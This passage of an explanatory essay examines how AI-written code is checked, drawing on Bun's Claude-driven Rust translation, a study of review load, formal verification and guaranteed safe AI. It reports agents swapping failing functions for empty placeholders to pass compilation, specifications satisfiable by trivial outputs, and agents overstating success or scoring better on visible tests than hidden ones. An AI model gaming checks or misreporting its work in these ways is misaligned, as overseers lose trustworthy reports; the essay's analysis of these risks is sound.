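The reviewing agents saw only the proposed change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught a memory bug in code that had compiled without errors. The new code passed a communication channel to an outside library to close. The library closes the channel a moment later and needs its memory until then, but Rust would have released that memory as soon as the function moved on. The library would then have used the released memory and released it a second time.

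The change added more than a million lines, and Sumner didn't read them all. He read many beside the Zig originals, checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

Some of these safeguards were more independent of the writers than others. Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, so a reviewer that started fresh could avoid the writer's attachment to its own code but not a misconception that both shared. The compiler and the tests had no such connection to the writers, and the tests were older than the translation, so Claude could not have built its misunderstandings of the new code into them.

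### Faults in code that looked right

By July, people had found 19 faults that the translation introduced, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and the team had fixed them all. The translation introduced at least that many, since some may have gone unnoticed and the new version was then available to the public only as a preview.

Sumner traces most of the 19 to code that looks the same in both languages but means different things. One example involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. The condition contained an instruction the program needed, which added a file to a list. Zig runs that instruction in every version of the program, but the compiler leaves the Rust assertion that Claude chose out of the version it builds for users. As a result, the list was incomplete for users even though it was correct in the version developers tested.

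The two lines had almost the same words in the same order. Both were easy to read, and their resemblance would have encouraged a reader to approve the new one. To catch the fault, the reader had to know how Rust handles assertions or test the version that users receive.

A reader could have caught another fault more easily. Bun keeps a list of long file names that grows in blocks, and the Zig version held 2,048 names per block. Claude wrote 64, with a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase, but it was never replaced. The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The size of those projects also exposed an old counting error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. When that error occurred, Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write to the wrong part of memory.

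Sumner reports that the translation also fixed 128 bugs still present in the last Zig release. In one test that built the same small project 2,000 times in a row, the old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609.

The compiler's guarantee does not fully cover the roughly 4 per cent of the Rust code that is in blocks marked "unsafe". In those blocks the programmer is responsible for some of the memory rules, often because the code calls a library written in another language. Since the merge, the team has run 11 rounds of security review on the program with a Claude tool. It has also tested the parts that read files with automatically generated inputs, 100 billion times so far. This testing has led to around 15 proposed repairs, which Claude writes and people review.

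### More changes than reviewers

Bun had an unusually thorough test suite and an expert who watched the work closely, so an ordinary company better shows what happens to review when AI-written code becomes routine. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can examine before they become part of the program) from January 2024 to April 2026.

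The firm reached its target in the tenth month, when it was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-generated. Total pull request volume was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review that included a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
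| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't account for the growth in the number of pull requests. For every 100 that the firm handled before, it now handled 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number that received a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but spread over far more code. Much of the remaining human review consisted of approvals without comment.

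He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, and they cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Their measures would also miss a security hole that nobody had yet exploited, or code that will be hard to change in three years.

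The result comes from one firm, which placed no limit on spending on AI tools. But the mechanism isn't specific to that firm. AI multiplies how much code each developer can write, but does much less to shorten the time a person needs to understand a change.

### Whether AI-written code is strange

The evidence suggests that this code is hard to check mainly because there is so much of it, and less because it is peculiar.

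Sumner prints a function from Bun in both Zig and Rust, and the two versions match almost line by line, including the comments. He says that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. The translation was meant to achieve this, so it shows that Claude can write in a familiar style when asked, but not whether it does so otherwise. Anthropic staff define good code partly as code that another engineer can understand and build on. Many of them believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. They don't all agree, and they work for the company that makes Claude.

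Outside research is mixed. He and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which AI tools made code lastingly more complex, left problems to fix later, or weakened developers' understanding of their own programs. Code by AI agents was also rewritten more often. But they also cite a controlled experiment that found no penalty when developers extended programs others had written with AI help. In their own data, reviewers left about 9 per cent more comments on AI-written pull requests than on others of similar size by the same person, and took about 20 per cent longer to approve them, but did not ask for more rounds of revision. These results suggest that the AI-written code takes somewhat more effort to follow, but is still far easier to understand than the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved.

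AI-written code tends to be readable because language models learn to program from code that people wrote for other people, and because engineers reject changes they can't follow. Both influences could weaken. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers to mathematics problems, its solutions became hard to read. The same could happen to the code of a model rewarded only when its programs pass tests. The studies above don't settle whether it does, because none compares a model's code before and after such training.

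Pressure toward unreadable code is likely to be strongest in tasks like one of Anthropic's regular tests, which scores Claude only on how much faster it can make a program that trains a small AI model. The program must still pass fixed checks. Massalin's superoptimizer had a similarly narrow goal, since it looked only for the shortest program. Claude Opus 4 made the training program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic does not report whether its engineers could follow the fastest versions. If they couldn't, they would have to trust that the checks covered everything that mattered.

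### A proof that an empty list can satisfy

A model can also supply a machine-checked proof along with its program, as in Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code.

Several languages support this. In Dafny and Verus (which works with Rust), the programmer writes the specification beside the code, as conditions that must hold before and after the code runs. The tool turns the code and specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver usually needs help with loops, so the model also has to write loop invariants. In Lean, the model writes more of the proof, and a small program checks each step. If the check fails, the model gets an error message and can try again.

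In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for a task they call vericoding, in which a model must write code and prove that the code meets a given specification. Models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The sets of problems differed, so these rates are a poor basis for comparing the languages themselves. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent within a year.

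When a model fails to find a proof, the checker rejects its program, so a success rate of 27 per cent means that the other 73 per cent of the programs were rejected. A rejected program is not necessarily faulty, and rejecting it wastes only time. People do not need to read the accepted programs or know how the model found them, but they do need to read the specification, because specifications are easy to get wrong.

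Suppose that somebody wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so nothing in it is out of order. The proof takes one line and is perfectly valid. Repairing the specification takes several attempts, as the list 3, 1, 3 shows:

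| The output must | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| Be in order | The empty list |
| Also have the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also contain the same values as the input, ignoring repeats | 1, 1, 3 |
| Also contain each value the same number of times | None |

The last version allows only 1, 3, 3. It is complete for sorting numbers but not for sorting a mailbox by date, because it doesn't determine the order of two messages from the same day. It also sets no speed requirement, so a program that tried every possible arrangement until it found an ordered one would pass.

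A model that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work might write a sorting program that returns an empty list, because that is the easiest solution to find. Similarly, during the translation of Bun, Sumner told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and some of them replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compile easily. In response, he had the reviewers reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of explanation.

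People can test a specification by giving it several plainly wrong outputs and checking whether it rejects them. This would have exposed the first three versions above within minutes. The test works as long as somebody can think of the wrong outputs. If the same model writes the specification, the code and the proof, people still have to read the specification, though four lines are easier to read than the several hundred lines of a fast sorting routine.

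Bun cannot be specified in four lines. A specification covering everything users expect from its half a million lines of code would be enormous, and much of what they expect is defined only by the old program's behaviour and its tests.

### Guarantees about the world outside the program

Some researchers want to extend proof from programs to everything an AI does. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including Omohundro, set out an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Anyone can then check the certificate, even if the AI itself is opaque.

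The reservoir that Steinhardt's method kept safe fits this pattern. In the world model, between 0 and 15 units of rain fall each day. The specification was that the reservoir must not overflow, and the verifier checked the arrows between two groups of water levels.

Andrew Dickson, who criticised the approach in an online essay later in 2024, would object to the first part. He argued that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the world only if the symbols describe the world correctly. If 25 units of rain could fall in a day, a reservoir that started at 59 under the approved rule would overflow on the fifth such day in a row, even though the proof would still be valid. Dickson thought that the most serious threats from AI, such as engineered diseases, involve systems far too complicated to model in enough detail, with starting conditions that nobody could measure precisely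 enough. He also doubted that AI would become good enough at building such models before the danger arrived.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already allowed for part of this. They accept a certificate that the probability of harm is below some limit, rather than requiring certainty. A world model can also be deliberately pessimistic. The reservoir's designers could allow for 40 units of rain a day, though the verifier would then approve fewer rules. But pessimism protects only against errors that somebody anticipated, so even a cautious model of rainfall would omit a landslide that blocks the outlet.

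Dickson's objections are much weaker against proofs about code alone. A sorting routine's specification mentions only lists, and the only part of the world that matters is the processor, which engineers have designed to be predictable. Many self-modifications are similar. An agent that proves its faster routine "chooses as before" needs no model of the world beyond the processor. It needs such a model when it must prove that its new choices are good, which is also when the Löbian obstacle appears.

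### Whether repeated correction is enough

Most developers have neither a proof that the code is correct nor time to read all of it, so they rely on correcting faults as they find them. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of automation in which people gradually stop reviewing code and instead improve the instructions and automatic checks. When something goes wrong, they ask what information the model lacked. He advises developers to make sure this cycle of checks works before moving to the next stage. Sumner follows the same idea when he changes the instructions and leaves the code to the agents.

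An online essay of August 2026 argues that this is inadequate for research on AI safety. Its main claim is that checking whether a real program does what somebody wanted takes judgement, because no specification lists every requirement. Repeated correction removes only the faults that show up in tests and scores.

The essay gives the example of a researcher who uses AI agents to search for better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one. The agents' scoring code has a bug that inflates the scores of some methods. The automated tests pass because they check only that data moves through the program. As a result, the researcher adopts a method that doesn't work and discards a better one. The researcher would probably have looked for the bug if it had made every method look useless, but few people look for bugs when they get the result they hoped for.

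The essay also cites evidence that agents misreport their work. Agents overstated their success in 34.7 per cent of the transcripts in one collection and 5.7 per cent in another. The SpecBench benchmark compares agents' results on tests they can see with their results on hidden ones. Among the worst cases, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program length. Newer models generally cheat less on any given task, as the essay acknowledges, but people then give them longer and harder tasks.

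The essay recommends that research teams understand the code behind their results, with experts concentrating on the most important parts. It does not claim that this is enough, since nobody can predict from the source code how a trained model will behave. It also accepts that the rule would slow AI research to the speed at which people can follow it, and counts this as an advantage. To follow the rule, a company like the one He and colleagues studied would have to hire many more reviewers or give up much of the extra output.

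Bun is good evidence for the other side, that faults can be corrected after release. Its faults made the program crash, lose track of files or print a stray letter after a package's name. Users noticed and reported them, and a bad release did limited harm before a better one replaced it. Later correction works badly for a fault that makes an unsafe model score as safe, because the first visible symptom may come after the model is in use.
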